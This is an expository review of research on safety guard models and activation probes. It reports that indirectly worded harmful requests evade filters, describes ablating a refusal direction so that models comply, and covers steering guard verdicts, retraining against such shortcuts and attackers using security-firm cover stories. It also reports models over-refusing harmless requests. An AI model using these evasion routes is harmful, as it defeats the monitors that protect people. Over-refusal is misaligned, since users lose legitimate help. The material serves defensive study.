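Karne then ran four guard models on the requests: Meta's Llama Guard 3, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, WildGuard, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which reasons about a written policy before it gives a verdict. Karne set each guard's threshold so that it flagged 1% of 10,000 harmless messages from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations, and kept that threshold for all three levels. The table's first three columns give the percentage of all 647 requests that each guard flagged. The last three give its recall on the requests that Gemma answered.

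| Guard | Flagged: indirect | Flagged: direct | Flagged: blunt | Recall on answered: indirect | Recall on answered: direct | Recall on answered: blunt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 15 | 77 | 94 | 4 | 35 | 50 |
| Qwen3Guard | 40 | 89 | 99 | 26 | 69 | 75 |
| WildGuard | 54 | 88 | 99 | 47 | 73 | 75 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 59 | 74 | 76 | 55 | 39 | 42 |

Every guard flagged more requests as the wording became blunter, although the aims were the same. Llama Guard 3 caught 94% of the blunt requests, so it would score well on a benchmark of such requests, but it caught only 4% of the indirect requests that Gemma answered. The percentages in the blunt column for answered requests are very uncertain because they are based on only 12 cases.

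The guards also did better on requests that Gemma refused anyway. In indirect wording, Llama Guard 3 caught 26% of the refused requests, 6.4 times its rate on the answered ones. The gap was smaller for Qwen3Guard (a ratio of 2.1) and WildGuard (1.4), and gpt-oss-safeguard caught the two groups at almost the same rate (1.1). According to the study's title, monitors "mostly" catch what the model already refuses, which describes Llama Guard 3 much better than gpt-oss-safeguard. Gemma would have answered about half of the indirect requests that gpt-oss-safeguard caught.

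Refused and answered requests differ in more than wording. Gemma might have answered the milder ones, which guards would also be less likely to flag. To check this, Karne compared requests within eight categories of harm. Averaged over the four guards, the ratio stayed above 1 in every category, from 1.13 to 1.88, but severity can still vary within a category. The rise in flag rates from indirect to blunt wording is stronger evidence about the effect of wording because it compares versions of the same 647 requests.

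Of the 344 requests that Gemma answered only in softer wording, 153 got past gpt-oss-safeguard, 177 past WildGuard, 245 past Qwen3Guard and 321 past Llama Guard 3. The gpt-oss-safeguard figure is somewhat unstable because the model's scores bunch so closely near the maximum that tiny numerical differences decide some verdicts. Between 17% and 25% of them changed from one run to another. Karne used the majority verdict of three runs.

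A lower score for softer wording is sometimes right. A guard model has only the text to judge by, and an innocent person is more likely to ask an indirect question than to announce an illegal purpose. A guard meant to estimate the sender's intent should take this into account. But if the answer would be dangerous no matter who received it, the wording should make little difference. The harmful answers to 297 of the requests suggest that many requests are of this kind, although the graders judged only whether the answers were harmful, not who might plausibly ask.

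### How a high AUROC can hide missed requests

Researchers often summarise a filter's performance with its AUROC (also called AUC, the measure used for hate detectors), which is the chance that the filter scores a random harmful request higher than a random harmless one. WildGuard's AUROC on the indirect requests was 0.96, but it flagged only 54% of them.

AUROC compares each harmful request with all the harmless ones, whereas recall at a 1% false-positive rate depends on the few harmless requests with the highest scores. Suppose there are 10,000 harmless requests, and every harmful request scores above 9,600 of them but below the other 400, so the AUROC is 0.96. To flag only 1% of the harmless requests, the operator has to set the threshold near the 100th-highest harmless score. Every harmful request scores below that threshold, so recall is zero.

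Real filters rarely fail this completely, but the same gap appears elsewhere. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) tested monitors for AI agents. One that used both activations and observable information had an AUROC of 0.957, but it caught only 64% of the harmful cases when its threshold was set for a false-positive rate of at most 5%.

Lowering the threshold catches some of the missed requests. When Karne allowed a false-positive rate of 10%, WildGuard let through 39 of the 344 requests instead of 177, but Llama Guard 3 still let through 272. If one request in a thousand is harmful, a 10% false-positive rate also produces at least 100 false alarms for each harmful request caught.

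The results also depend on which harmless messages set the threshold. Karne repeated the calibration with LMSYS-Chat, another collection of real conversations, whose harmless messages tended to score higher. Keeping false alarms at 1% then required higher thresholds, and WildGuard let through 258 of the 344 requests. An operator whose users often discuss sensitive subjects should expect a guard model to catch a smaller share of harmful requests than the main results suggest.

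### Activation probes

A probe reads the protected model's activations, so it might detect harm that those activations encode even when the model fails to act on it. Karne trained two probes on Gemma's activations for 3,000 labelled prompts. The linear probe reads the last token of the request, and the attention probe learns which tokens to give more weight. A third monitor, Latent Guard, checks whether a request's activations are closer to the average for 100 harmful prompts or the average for 100 harmless ones.

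The table compares these monitors with WildGuard on indirect requests, at the same 1% false-positive rate.

| Monitor | AUROC | Recall on refused requests | Recall on answered requests | Let through, of 344 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.91 | 67% | 21% | 270 |
| Attention probe | 0.92 | 71% | 22% | 259 |
| Latent Guard | 0.83 | 66% | 24% | 261 |
| WildGuard | 0.96 | 63% | 47% | 177 |

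The three activation monitors were slightly better than WildGuard on requests that Gemma refused and much worse on those it answered. Four other versions of the probes, which read different tokens, also missed most of the 344 requests. For this purpose, access to Gemma's activations was less useful than a good separate model that reads the text.

### Why combining filters helped little

Operators often use several filters in the hope that one will catch what another misses. The best pair in Karne's tests was WildGuard with gpt-oss-safeguard. When each guard kept its own threshold and either could flag a request, the pair let through 108 of the 344 requests, while gpt-oss-safeguard alone let through 153.

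The pair also produced more false alarms, with a false-positive rate of 1.8%, because the two guards flagged partly different harmless messages. At that rate, gpt-oss-safeguard alone let through only 116 requests. To bring the pair back to 1%, Karne had to make both guards flag fewer messages, and the pair then let through 163 requests. None of the 21 possible pairs beat the best single guard under this rule. All seven monitors together let through 184 requests.

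Karne attributes this to a shared blind spot, and 15 of the 21 pairs did miss the same requests more often than chance would predict. But the stricter thresholds seem to matter more. If WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard had missed requests independently, the pair would still have let through about 149 requests at a combined rate of 1%, hardly fewer than the best single guard. Overlapping misses account for the remaining 14.

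Averaging the two guards' scores worked better than flagging a request when either guard did, and let through 133 requests at the same 1% rate. With averaging, a request that both guards scored as moderately suspicious could exceed the threshold. Averaging beat the best single guard only for this pair. Adding a weak filter such as Llama Guard 3 made the result worse because its low scores lowered the average.

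### Directions for harm and refusal

To find out why the model and the guards missed similar requests, Karne measured how their activations change as the wording softens. The method treats activations as points in space. If a model's activations had only two numbers, they might average (5, 2) for harmful requests and (1, 2) for harmless ones. Subtracting the second average from the first gives (4, 0), a direction that points from harmless to harmful. A new request's harm reading is how far its activations lie along this direction. Real models have thousands of numbers for each token at each layer, but the calculation is the same.

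In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used this method on 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they subtracted the average activations for 128 harmless instructions from those for 128 harmful ones, at many layers and positions, and kept the direction that most strongly controlled refusal. Removing this direction made the models answer harmful instructions that they normally refused, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, with the direction added, Gemma 7B refused to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

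This experiment shows that the direction controls refusal. It doesn't show whether the direction represents harm, because the models normally refused the harmful instructions and accepted the harmless ones. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, separated the two by studying exceptions, such as harmful requests that a model answered. They recorded activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last token before the reply, which is part of the formatting around every message. For the harmful requests that the model answered, the activations at the end of the request resembled those for other harmful requests, but the activations just before the reply resembled those for harmless requests that the model also answered.

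The team then asked models whether a request could cause harm and had them answer "Certainly" or "No". For a request to bake a cake, adding the harm direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No". For a dangerous request, Zhao and colleagues report that adding the refusal direction changed "Certainly" to "No". The model used a word of refusal even though "No" meant in this test that the request was harmless. The two directions therefore have different effects. In Llama 2, their cosine similarity was only about 0.1, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 unrelated ones. *HARC* (2026) also treats harm and refusal as separable directions and trains models to link them more closely.

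Zhao and colleagues found that some attacks lower a model's refusal reading while its harm reading stays high. In Karne's study, however, indirect wording lowered both readings. Among the 284 requests that Gemma refused in direct wording and answered in indirect wording, the harm reading fell by 2.4 standard deviations and the refusal reading by 5.0. One standard deviation here is the typical spread of readings among harmless messages. The lower harm reading explains why Latent Guard, which flags requests with a harm reading above 2.1, did poorly. The indirect requests that Gemma answered averaged 1.2, compared with 3.1 for those it refused.

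The harm reading may not measure harm alone, so a lower reading doesn't prove that Gemma no longer recognised the harm. A direction calculated from averages includes anything that differs between the two groups of examples. If the harmful examples were also blunter, the reading would partly measure bluntness. Softer wording would then lower it even if Gemma still recognised the harm in some other way.

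### Whether a harm reading is an independent check

An activation monitor might also reflect the model's decision to refuse rather than the harmfulness of the request. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) tested this with 15 open models and 38 ways of reading their activations.

The test used requests that one model refused and another answered. A monitor that judges only the request should rank these requests in much the same way whichever model it reads, while the scores of a monitor that copies the model's decision should follow each model's own refusals. The measure of this dependence is 0 for scores that are the same across models and about 0.45 for a direct reading of each model's tendency to refuse. Latent Guard scored 0.04 at the end of the request and 0.23 just before the reply, so the later reading depended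 much more on the model's own decision.

One of the team's harmless prompts, which asked for synonyms of "happy" that the writer could "murder" in an essay, shows the difference. Llama 3 answered it, and only the reading taken at the end of the request raised a false alarm, apparently because of the word "murder". Gemma 3 refused it, and only the reading taken just before the reply raised a false alarm, repeating the model's mistake in refusing.

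The team also compared the monitors with the model's refusals as a way of detecting harm. On 2,248 reworded requests, the typical model refused 32% of the harmful ones and 4.5% of the harmless ones. When set to flag harmless requests as often as each model refused them, Latent Guard caught 23% of the harmful requests if it read the end of the request and 44% if it read the point just before the reply. Part of the second figure's gain over refusal arose because the team counted refusals by searching replies for standard phrases, which missed refusals worded differently. In a check of 135 replies to harmful requests that this method had counted as answers, only 13 gave harmful help.

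Mishra and colleagues conclude that Karne's explanation, in which explicitness affects both the model and the monitor, fits the reading taken at the end of the request, just before the reply. At that point the monitor is reading the model's decision, so it misses what the model misses. It can predict a refusal with little compute, but it cannot independently check the model's decision.

The two studies rank the filters differently. Llama Guard 3 beat Latent Guard on all 15 of Mishra and colleagues' models, but caught far fewer of the indirect requests that got an answer in Karne's tests. The harmless prompts may be part of the reason, since Mishra and colleagues chose misleading ones and Karne used ordinary conversations. Latent Guard also did better in an earlier account of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, with 75% accuracy on persuasive requests to a Qwen2 model, against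 17.8% for Llama Guard 3. A ranking from one test may therefore not hold for another site's traffic.

### Changing a verdict without changing the text

Karne's most direct evidence about guards comes from steering, which means changing a model's activations while it processes a text. Karne used half of the requests to calculate a direction for explicitness, which is the average change in Qwen3Guard's activations from the indirect version of a request to the blunt one. Karne then took the indirect requests in the other half that Gemma had answered and added this direction to the guard's activations for them. The new activations are h + αd, where h is the original activations, d is the average change, and α sets the strength. At α = 1, the activations move about as far as a blunt rewrite of the request would move them.

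The table shows the percentage of these requests that Qwen3Guard flagged. The last three columns are controls.

| Strength (α) | Explicitness direction | Same, with harm direction removed | Explicitness direction from harmless requests | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26 | 26 | 26 | 26 |
| 0.1 | 42 | 35 | 37 | 27 |
| 0.2 | 57 | 40 | 47 | 28 |
| 0.5 | 91 | 57 | 70 | 28 |
| 1 | 100 | 85 | 96 | 26 |

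Half a step raised the guard's flag rate on the same indirect text from 26% to 91%. Random changes of the same size had almost no effect, so the increase did not come just from disturbing the guard.

As another control, Karne rewrote 450 ordinary WildChat messages, none with harmful content, at the same three levels and calculated the explicitness direction from the difference between the indirect and blunt versions. Half a step in this direction still raised the share of harmful requests that the guard flagged to 70%.

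In the control with the harm direction removed, about half of the effect remained at half a step and about four-fifths at a full step, while the guard's harm reading hardly moved. Explicitness therefore seems to affect the verdict partly in a way that this reading does not measure. But Qwen3Guard may represent harm in several ways, and Karne notes that removing one direction cannot rule out the others. On its own, the harm reading would have caught only 13% of the answered indirect requests, half as many as the guard's actual verdicts caught, so the guard uses more than this direction.

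The steering test covered only harmful requests, so it does not show whether blunt wording alone is enough for the guard to flag a request. Other results suggest it is not. Karne also ran the four guards on 250 harmless requests that contain an alarming word, such as "kill" in a question about a computer program. WildGuard flagged none, Qwen3Guard flagged 0.4%, Llama Guard 3 flagged 1.6% and gpt-oss-safeguard flagged 4%. The guards seem to flag a request only when it has both a harmful subject and fairly explicit wording, which would explain why they miss the same subject in softer words.

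### How a guard learns a shortcut

If nearly all the harmful requests in a guard's training data are explicit, the guard can learn to rely on explicit wording and miss indirect requests. Karne found that retraining a guard on all three wordings closed most of the gap, which supports this explanation. However, the companies behind some of these guards have not published their training data, so outsiders cannot check the explanation directly for those guards.

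*When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) examines guards that judge a model's answers instead of the user's requests, and traces a related shortcut to published training data. WildGuard's training data contains 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts, all labeled "unharmful". Each label is reasonable, but together they teach the guard to treat refusal language as a sign of safety. The team found that guards sometimes passed answers with harmful content because the answers also contained a refusal.

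The effect was strongest in guards trained on this kind of one-sided data. It was much weaker in two guards whose training data included a wider variety of safe answers, such as explanations of a danger or offers of other help. This pattern is consistent with the training data causing the effect, though the guards may differ in other ways too. Feng and colleagues also found the shortcut in Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, two of the guards that missed many indirect requests in Karne's study. Labelling each example carefully will not prevent either shortcut, because a style of wording can appear almost entirely under one label even when every label is correct.

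### How far the results extend

Karne's tests on Qwen3-32B support the Gemma results for model behaviour and text guards. Qwen answered 482 requests in indirect wording, 114 in direct wording and 27 in blunt wording. The best guard let through 195 of the 470 requests that Qwen answered only in softer wording, and Qwen gave harmful answers to 186 of those. However, gpt-oss-safeguard flagged indirect requests at about the same rate whether Qwen refused or answered them. The probes and harm readings came only from Gemma, and the steering test only from Qwen3Guard. Llama Guard 3's internal harm reading also rose with blunter wording, but Karne did not steer that model.

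The rewriting may have changed more than explicitness. Indirect versions could include a hypothetical situation or an innocent-sounding reason for asking, so some of the effect could come from these additions. Their median length was 46 tokens, compared with 20 for direct versions and 32 for blunt ones. Blunt versions could also state a malicious purpose, which gives a filter more evidence as well as harsher words. A test that varied only directness, without adding a reason or motive, would show how much of the difference comes from explicitness.

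Language models wrote nearly all of the indirect versions. Only 14 of the 647 original requests were already indirect, so the study provides little evidence about how people with harmful aims word their requests. A guard might also react to the style of the rewriting model. Karne dropped 29 requests, mostly about biological harm, because that model refused to rewrite them, so the results may not apply to that subject. Every test used a single message, so the results don't cover cases where earlier messages reveal the purpose of an indirect question.

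All the requests were in English, and results from other languages do not establish whether softer wording has the same effect there. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested 61 model configurations, but no guards, on 315 prompts in ten languages. They estimated how much harder each prompt was to handle safely in a given language than expected from its difficulty in English and the general difficulty of that language. GPT-5.2 rated how clearly harmful each prompt was, and they found no significant link between these ratings and the extra difficulty.

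That finding does not contradict Karne's. Ambiguity here means doubt about whether a prompt is harmful at all, whereas Karne varied how directly a harmful request states its aim. Zhang and colleagues compared translations of the same prompt, not softer and blunter versions within one language. GPT-5.2 also rated 45 of the 315 supposedly harmful prompts benign or mostly harmless, which is a problem with the test.

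Translation can change how threatening a request sounds. Native speakers examined 30 accurately translated prompts with unusually large gaps and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12. Five of those 12 translations sounded less threatening, less specific, or more formal or casual than the English. The sample is too small to show how often this happens. English was the least safe language for 22 of the 61 configurations, so tests in English do not necessarily show a model at its safest.

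## Training classifiers so that wording does not decide

Karne concludes from retraining guard models that, as a general rule, a style of wording that appears under only one label becomes a shortcut. The company Astroware AI met this problem with languages while developing its guard model *HaloGuard 1.0*. An early design translated only the harmful requests in the English training data, and the guard learned to treat other scripts as a sign of danger. It rated the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as almost certainly unsafe. Translating harmless requests as well solved the problem.

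### Counterfactual pairs

A counterfactual pair is two training texts that differ in one chosen respect, such as tone, and are otherwise as alike as possible. Suppose a hotel wants a classifier that finds reviews by dissatisfied guests. It has 100 labelled reviews, 50 from satisfied guests who wrote politely and 50 from dissatisfied guests who swore. The rule "swearing means dissatisfied" labels all 100 correctly, so the classifier can fit the data without learning anything about beds or heating, and it will then miss complaints that are written politely.

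The hotel can write a counterpart to each review that keeps the opinion and changes the tone.

| | Satisfied | Dissatisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Polite | Thank you, breakfast was excellent. | Thank you for the welcome, but the heating never worked. |
| Swearing | Damn, that was a good breakfast. | The damn heating never worked. |

With 50 reviews in each cell, the swearing rule gets only 100 of 200 right, so the classifier has to learn from what guests write about the hotel. All four cells matter. If the hotel added only the polite complaints, the classifier would still label a delighted guest who swore as dissatisfied. If its satisfied guests had all written in a plain, neutral style, adding polite complaints would teach the classifier that politeness is a sign of dissatisfaction.

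Other pairs keep most of the words but change the meaning, as with "the heating never worked" and "the heating never failed". *HaloGuard 1.0* builds on work by Kaushik and colleagues (2020), who edited texts just enough to change their correct labels. Classifiers trained on the original texts failed on the edited ones, and vice versa.

A guard model needs two kinds of training pairs. The first matches a harmful request with a softer rewording that keeps its aim, which teaches the model that soft wording does not make a request safe. The second matches a harmful request with a harmless one that uses the same alarming words, so the model learns not to treat a request as harmful because of those words alone.

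### Measuring over-refusal

Training a guard to catch more harmful requests can also make it refuse or flag more harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones, which is called over-refusal. Researchers often measure over-refusal with XSTest and OR-Bench, which contain different kinds of text.

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 harmless, handwritten questions, 25 for each of ten types. Some use a word with two meanings, as in a question about where to buy a can of Coke. Others mention a harmless target (gutting a fish), a harmless setting (building a weapon in Minecraft) or a historical event. The set also has 200 harmful questions, made by slightly editing the harmless ones, to identify models that answer everything.

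In 2023, Meta's Llama 2 refused 38% of the harmless questions outright and another 22% in part. It told the person looking for Coke that the request was illegal. Without Meta's system prompt, it refused 14% outright and 16% in part. GPT-4 refused 6% outright and 2% in part. Röttger and colleagues attribute the refusals to "lexical overfitting", or oversensitivity to particular words.

Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *OR-Bench*, automatically generated 80,000 harmless prompts. A language model with few safety restrictions wrote harmful requests and turned each into five harmless ones on a related subject. Its instructions discouraged fictional settings and reassuring words such as "safe", so many prompts approach a sensitive subject indirectly. Three other models then voted on whether each prompt was harmless. The team estimates that under 2% of the accepted prompts are harmful, but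 some are debatable. One asks for legitimate ways to keep assets from being discovered, a question that could come from someone afraid of burglars or someone hiding money during a divorce.

OR-Bench also has 600 harmful prompts and a hard subset of about 1,000 harmless prompts that several leading models had refused. Across 32 models, those that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones (a rank correlation of 0.89, where 1 would mean identical rankings). Most models were therefore safer partly because they refused more prompts of both kinds.

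XSTest has since become too easy for leading models. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, tested six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in August 2026. The models refused only 0.4% to 2.8% of XSTest's harmless questions, but 15.2% to 45.2% of the prompts in FalseReject, a newer harmless set. On the hard OR-Bench prompts, Anthropic's separate safety classifier caused nearly three-quarters of the over-refusal for Claude Opus 5, blocking 17.4% of requests while the model itself refused another 6.2%.

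Over-refusal is worse in some specialist fields. *RefusalBench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 refused harmless biology research requests 91.7% of the time, although this figure comes from just 12 requests, each sent five times. According to *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026), Claude Fable 5 came last of four models on several medical tests because it refused so many questions, but came first on the questions it answered.

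### Retraining a guard on several wordings

Karne used the indirect, direct and blunt versions of the harmful requests to retrain Qwen3Guard. Of the 647 requests, 450 were used for training and 197 for testing, and no version of a test request appeared in the training data. Karne retrained the guard on several data mixtures, each time resetting the threshold so that the guard flagged 1% of ordinary messages.

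In the table, "answered indirect requests" are the 105 test requests that the model Gemma answered when they were worded indirectly. The last column shows recall averaged over 24 outside sets of harmful requests.

| Training data | Recall on answered indirect requests | Harmless indirect messages flagged | XSTest questions flagged | Recall on outside sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 44% |
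| Harmful requests in their original wording, ordinary messages | 42% | 0.2% | 13.7% | 46% |
| The same, plus OR-Bench prompts | 4% | 0% | 9.6% | 33% |
| Harmful requests in three wordings, ordinary messages | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% | 64% |
| Harmful and harmless requests in three wordings | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% | 55% |
| Both in three wordings, plus OR-Bench prompts | 91% | about 2% | 8.3% | 44% |
| Both in three wordings, plus matched examples and distillation | 88% | 1.1% | 4.8% | 52% |

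Training on the harmful requests in their original wording helped a little, but few of those were indirect. When trained on all three wordings, the guard caught nearly every indirect request that Gemma would have answered. It also flagged 16% of harmless messages that Karne had reworded indirectly. Indirect harmful requests had been added to its training data without indirect harmless ones, so the guard learned to associate indirect wording with harm.

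Karne then replaced the ordinary training messages with 450 harmless ones, each in the same three wordings. False alarms on indirect messages fell to 1.1%, while recall fell only from 98% to 89%.

Training also made the guard flag more harmless questions, as the XSTest column shows. Even training on the original harmful requests raised the share flagged from 0.4% to 13.7%. The harmful requests contained alarming words and the ordinary messages rarely did, so the guard learned to treat the words themselves as signs of harm.

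The same steps had similar effects on Llama Guard 3. Training it on harmful requests in three wordings raised its recall from 5% to 99% but made it flag 38% of harmless indirect messages. Adding harmless requests in three wordings cut these false flags to 1.3% and left recall at about 90%. The model still flagged 30% of the XSTest questions, three times as many as Qwen3Guard.

### Why OR-Bench examples backfired

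Karne tested whether training on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones reduces false alarms on alarming words. Adding 1,350 such prompts from OR-Bench to the training data for the version trained on both kinds of request in three wordings barely changed the XSTest result. It also lowered recall on outside sets from 55% to 44%, the same as before retraining. On requests accompanied by a persuasive argument, recall fell from 36% to 4%, below the original guard's 8%.

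Karne attributes this to the OR-Bench prompts, which are indirect, touch on harmful subjects and are all labelled "safe". Persuasive harmful requests have a similar style, so the guard learned to treat that style as a sign of safety whether or not the request was harmful.

Another of Karne's experiments added the same number of harmless examples, 1,350, but built them from 450 harmless requests with alarming words, each written in all three wordings. Recall on outside sets stayed at 53%, so the loss did not come just from adding more harmless examples or training for longer. However, the two sets of examples differ in more than style, and mislabelled OR-Bench prompts may have caused some of the loss.

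Adding the OR-Bench prompts to the three wordings did not lower recall on Karne's own indirect test requests. The training data still contained harmful requests written in the same way, so a developer who tested only on such variants would have missed the loss.

The last row of the table combines these matched examples with distillation, which here means training the new guard to stay close to the original guard's verdicts on harmless text. For each harmless example, the quantity that training tries to minimise is

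−log p(safe) + Σ s log(s/t),

where p(safe) is the probability the new guard gives to the correct label, and s and t are the probabilities that the new and original guards give to each possible verdict. The second term is a penalty for disagreement. Suppose there are only two verdicts and the original guard gives a harmless request a 2% chance of being unsafe. If the new guard says 3%, the penalty is about 0.002. If it says 30%, the penalty is about 0.58. Harmful examples have no such penalty, so the guard can still change its mind about them.

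Matched examples cut the share of XSTest questions flagged from 9.4% to 6.8%, and adding distillation cut it to 4.8%. The test used only 250 questions, so the effect of each step alone is uncertain. The combination kept recall on indirect requests at 88% and raised recall on jailbreak-style and other adversarial sets from 69% to 74%, but recall on persuasive requests fell from 36% to 23%. The retrained guard still flagged far more XSTest questions than the original, so an operator whose users often ask harmless questions with alarming words might prefer not to retrain this way.

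The matched examples worked only when the training data also included ordinary text. When Karne used them as the only harmless training data, the guard scored 7% to 11% of ordinary messages as almost certainly unsafe. Keeping false alarms at 1% then required such a high threshold that recall on indirect requests fell to 40%.

### Training on stated intent

In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) train a guard model to state what the user wants before it gives a verdict. For the polite request about a former partner's e-mail, the stated intent might be "to read someone's messages without permission".

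The team chose 1,275 prompts that were hard for a set of classifiers to judge, all from WildGuard's dataset, WildGuardMix. People wrote a one-sentence intent for each prompt and labelled the prompt safe or harmful. They agreed only moderately with each other on the labels (a kappa of 0.55), and their labels matched the original dataset's on 72% of the prompts.

The table shows the average F1 on five safety benchmarks for versions of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model.

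| Training | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.749 |
| Write the intent, then the label | 0.792 |
| The same, then learn to prefer the human answer to one with a wrong intent and label | 0.795 (mean of ten runs; selected run 0.812) |
| Reinforcement learning with a reward for the correct label | 0.818 |
| Reinforcement learning with a reward for the correct label and intent | 0.836 |

The best version slightly outperformed GPT-5.4 (0.815) and the strongest existing guard in the comparison (0.809). Its training reward multiplied separate scores for format, label, length and intent, so an answer with the wrong label received no reward. Another language model scored the intent by comparing it with the human-provided one. That model agreed with an expert on only 74% of a sample, so the reward was noisy.

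Both reinforcement learning versions had to write out an intent, so the difference of 0.018 between them measures only the benefit of rewarding an accurate one. A separate experiment with explanations from larger models comes closer to measuring how much writing the intent helps. Explanations that included an intent worked better than those without one in 9 of 12 combinations of models.

Identifying the intent correctly does not guarantee the right label. The simpler guard, trained only to write the intent and then the label, sometimes described a harmless intent correctly but still flagged the request, apparently because of an alarming word. In other cases, it gave a harmful request's cover story as the real intent. Reinforcement learning mainly corrected the first kind of error, while learning from wrong intents more often corrected the second.

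### Crossing topics with framings

*HaloGuard 1.0* applies counterfactual pairs on a much larger scale, with about 1.26 million training and test prompts in 46 languages. It divides harmful and harmless subjects into 2,940 narrow topics. For every harmful topic, a language model wrote harmless prompts that use the same vocabulary for a legitimate purpose, such as journalism, law or medicine. The word "accelerant", for example, appears in prompts about setting fires and in prompts about investigating them.

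The developers then added role play, claims of authority and educational purposes to harmful and harmless requests alike, so the guard cannot tell from a user's claim to be a teacher whether the request is harmful. They also combined these framings with changes of format to stop the guard from relying on any single framing or format. They kept all versions of a prompt, including its harmless counterpart and translations, together in either the training data or the test data.

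The smaller guard, with 0.8 billion parameters, averaged an F1 score of 90.9 out of 100 on seven benchmarks, and the larger one, with 4 billion, averaged 92.1. The best competing open guard scored 87.0. The smaller guard wrongly flagged 4.3% of harmless prompts. For the larger one, the company's report gives 3.5% in its summary and 4.7% in its results.

These scores cannot show how much the pairs helped, because the company did not train a comparison guard without them. The amount of data could explain part of the gain. The company also reviewed 1,420 of its guards' errors and attributed most of the apparent misses to wrong benchmark labels, but it judged those labels against its own policy.

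### Removing shortcuts from reasoning models

The same problem affects refusal training. In *DeShortcut-Align*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that safety training had tied reasoning models' refusals to alarming words and to the formatting around a message, such as the marker that opens the user's turn. The models blocked fewer harmful requests when that formatting was missing.

Their remedy has three steps:

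1. Hide one word of a harmful request at a time and measure how much the probability of the model's refusal changes.
2. Have GPT-4o write harmless requests that contain the most influential words, and train the model to answer them.
3. Train the model to give the same safe answers when it cannot see the formatting.

The table shows what each part contributed to a 7-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning. The over-refusal rate is the average for XSTest and two similar test sets.

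| Training | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests blocked | Average drop without formatting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 1.7% | 46% | 1.2 points |
| Standard safety training | 74.3% | 99.9% | 6.5 points |
| With the harmless requests only | 28.7% | 98% | 12.9 points |
| With the formatting step only | 70.0% | 99% | 2.6 points |
| With both | 31.0% | 97% | 3.6 points |

Discouraging one shortcut made the model rely more on the other. Training on the new harmless requests alone sharply reduced over-refusal but doubled the model's dependence on formatting. The full method reduced both, although the model still refused 31% of harmless requests. For a larger model, that rate fell from 42% to 20%.

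Adding harmless examples reduced over-refusal more than choosing their words carefully did. In a test with ordinary supervised training, over-refusal fell from 49% to 35% with randomly picked words and to 28% with the most influential ones. Both versions blocked fewer harmful requests than standard training did, by about 4 points with the most influential words and 10 points with random words.

### Which gains carry over to unseen data

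Karne's largest gain, from 24% to 98% recall on indirect requests, comes from a test that closely resembles the training data. The test requests were new, but they came from the same three benchmarks, and the same language model had reworded them. On the outside sets, which are a harder test, recall on persuasive requests rose from 8% to 36% after training on harmful and harmless requests in three wordings, even though the training did not target that style. However, 21 of the 24 sets are variations on the requests in SORRY-Bench, so the sets are not independent tests.

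Loosening the original guard's threshold would produce about the same average gain as retraining. If it could flag 2% of ordinary messages instead of 1%, its recall on the outside sets would be 53%, close to that of the guard trained with matched examples and distillation at 1%. It would also flag only 1.6% of XSTest questions, compared with 4.8% for the retrained guard. But on Karne's indirect requests, the original guard caught only 68% even when it could flag 10% of ordinary messages. Retraining therefore helped much more with the kind of rewording used in training than with harmful requests in general.

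Ferrao and colleagues took their training prompts from the same source as one of their five benchmarks, and used separate parts of two others to choose the final version of each guard. They did not use the remaining two, XSTest and OpenAI's moderation set, for training or selection. On these two, rewarding the correct intent raised the average F1 from 0.851 to 0.884. This gain was larger than on the other three, so the overlap does not explain the improvement.

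The overlap is greater for *HaloGuard 1.0*, whose developers modeled their own prompts on the training portions of WildGuard, ToxicChat and Aegis. The larger guard had its biggest leads on WildGuard's test set and ToxicChat, where it beat the best competing score by 7 to 9 points. Two of the three benchmarks with no listed overlap were so easy that several guards scored near 100. On the third, OpenAI's moderation set, the larger guard scored 87.4 and the best competitor 81.0, which is the clearest evidence that its training carries over to other benchmarks.

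Liu and colleagues tested over-refusal on sets separate from their training data, so the drop from 74% to 31% is an improvement on unseen requests. Their method also raised the share of attacks blocked from 93% to 98% across three automated attack methods.

Of these four studies, only Karne's tests whether a guard still catches a harmful request when its wording changes and its aim does not.

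## Judging the answer and the conversation as well as the request

A student who has forgotten a password and an attacker who wants to read someone else's mail can send a chatbot the same polite sentence, asking how to get back into a locked e-mail account. Retraining a guard on more wordings cannot help it tell them apart, because it receives identical text from both. Further evidence has to come from the answer, the rest of the conversation or the history of the user's chatbot account.

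### Offenders with professional cover stories

AI companies' own investigations show that some offenders claim respectable purposes. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes attackers, probably sponsored by the Chinese state, who used Claude against about thirty organisations and broke into a few. They told Claude that it worked for a legitimate security firm and was doing defensive testing, and each task they gave it looked innocent on its own.

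Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) adds several similar cases. A user working on a Chinese anti-torpedo system claimed to be an American defence manufacturer. A procurement manager in Moscow, probably buying for Russian government and defence customers, said some instruments were for civilian biomedical work. Anthropic notes that each of this user's requests for quotes and supplier lists seemed mundane on its own. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, and it can report only what it detected, so they do not show how common false claims are.

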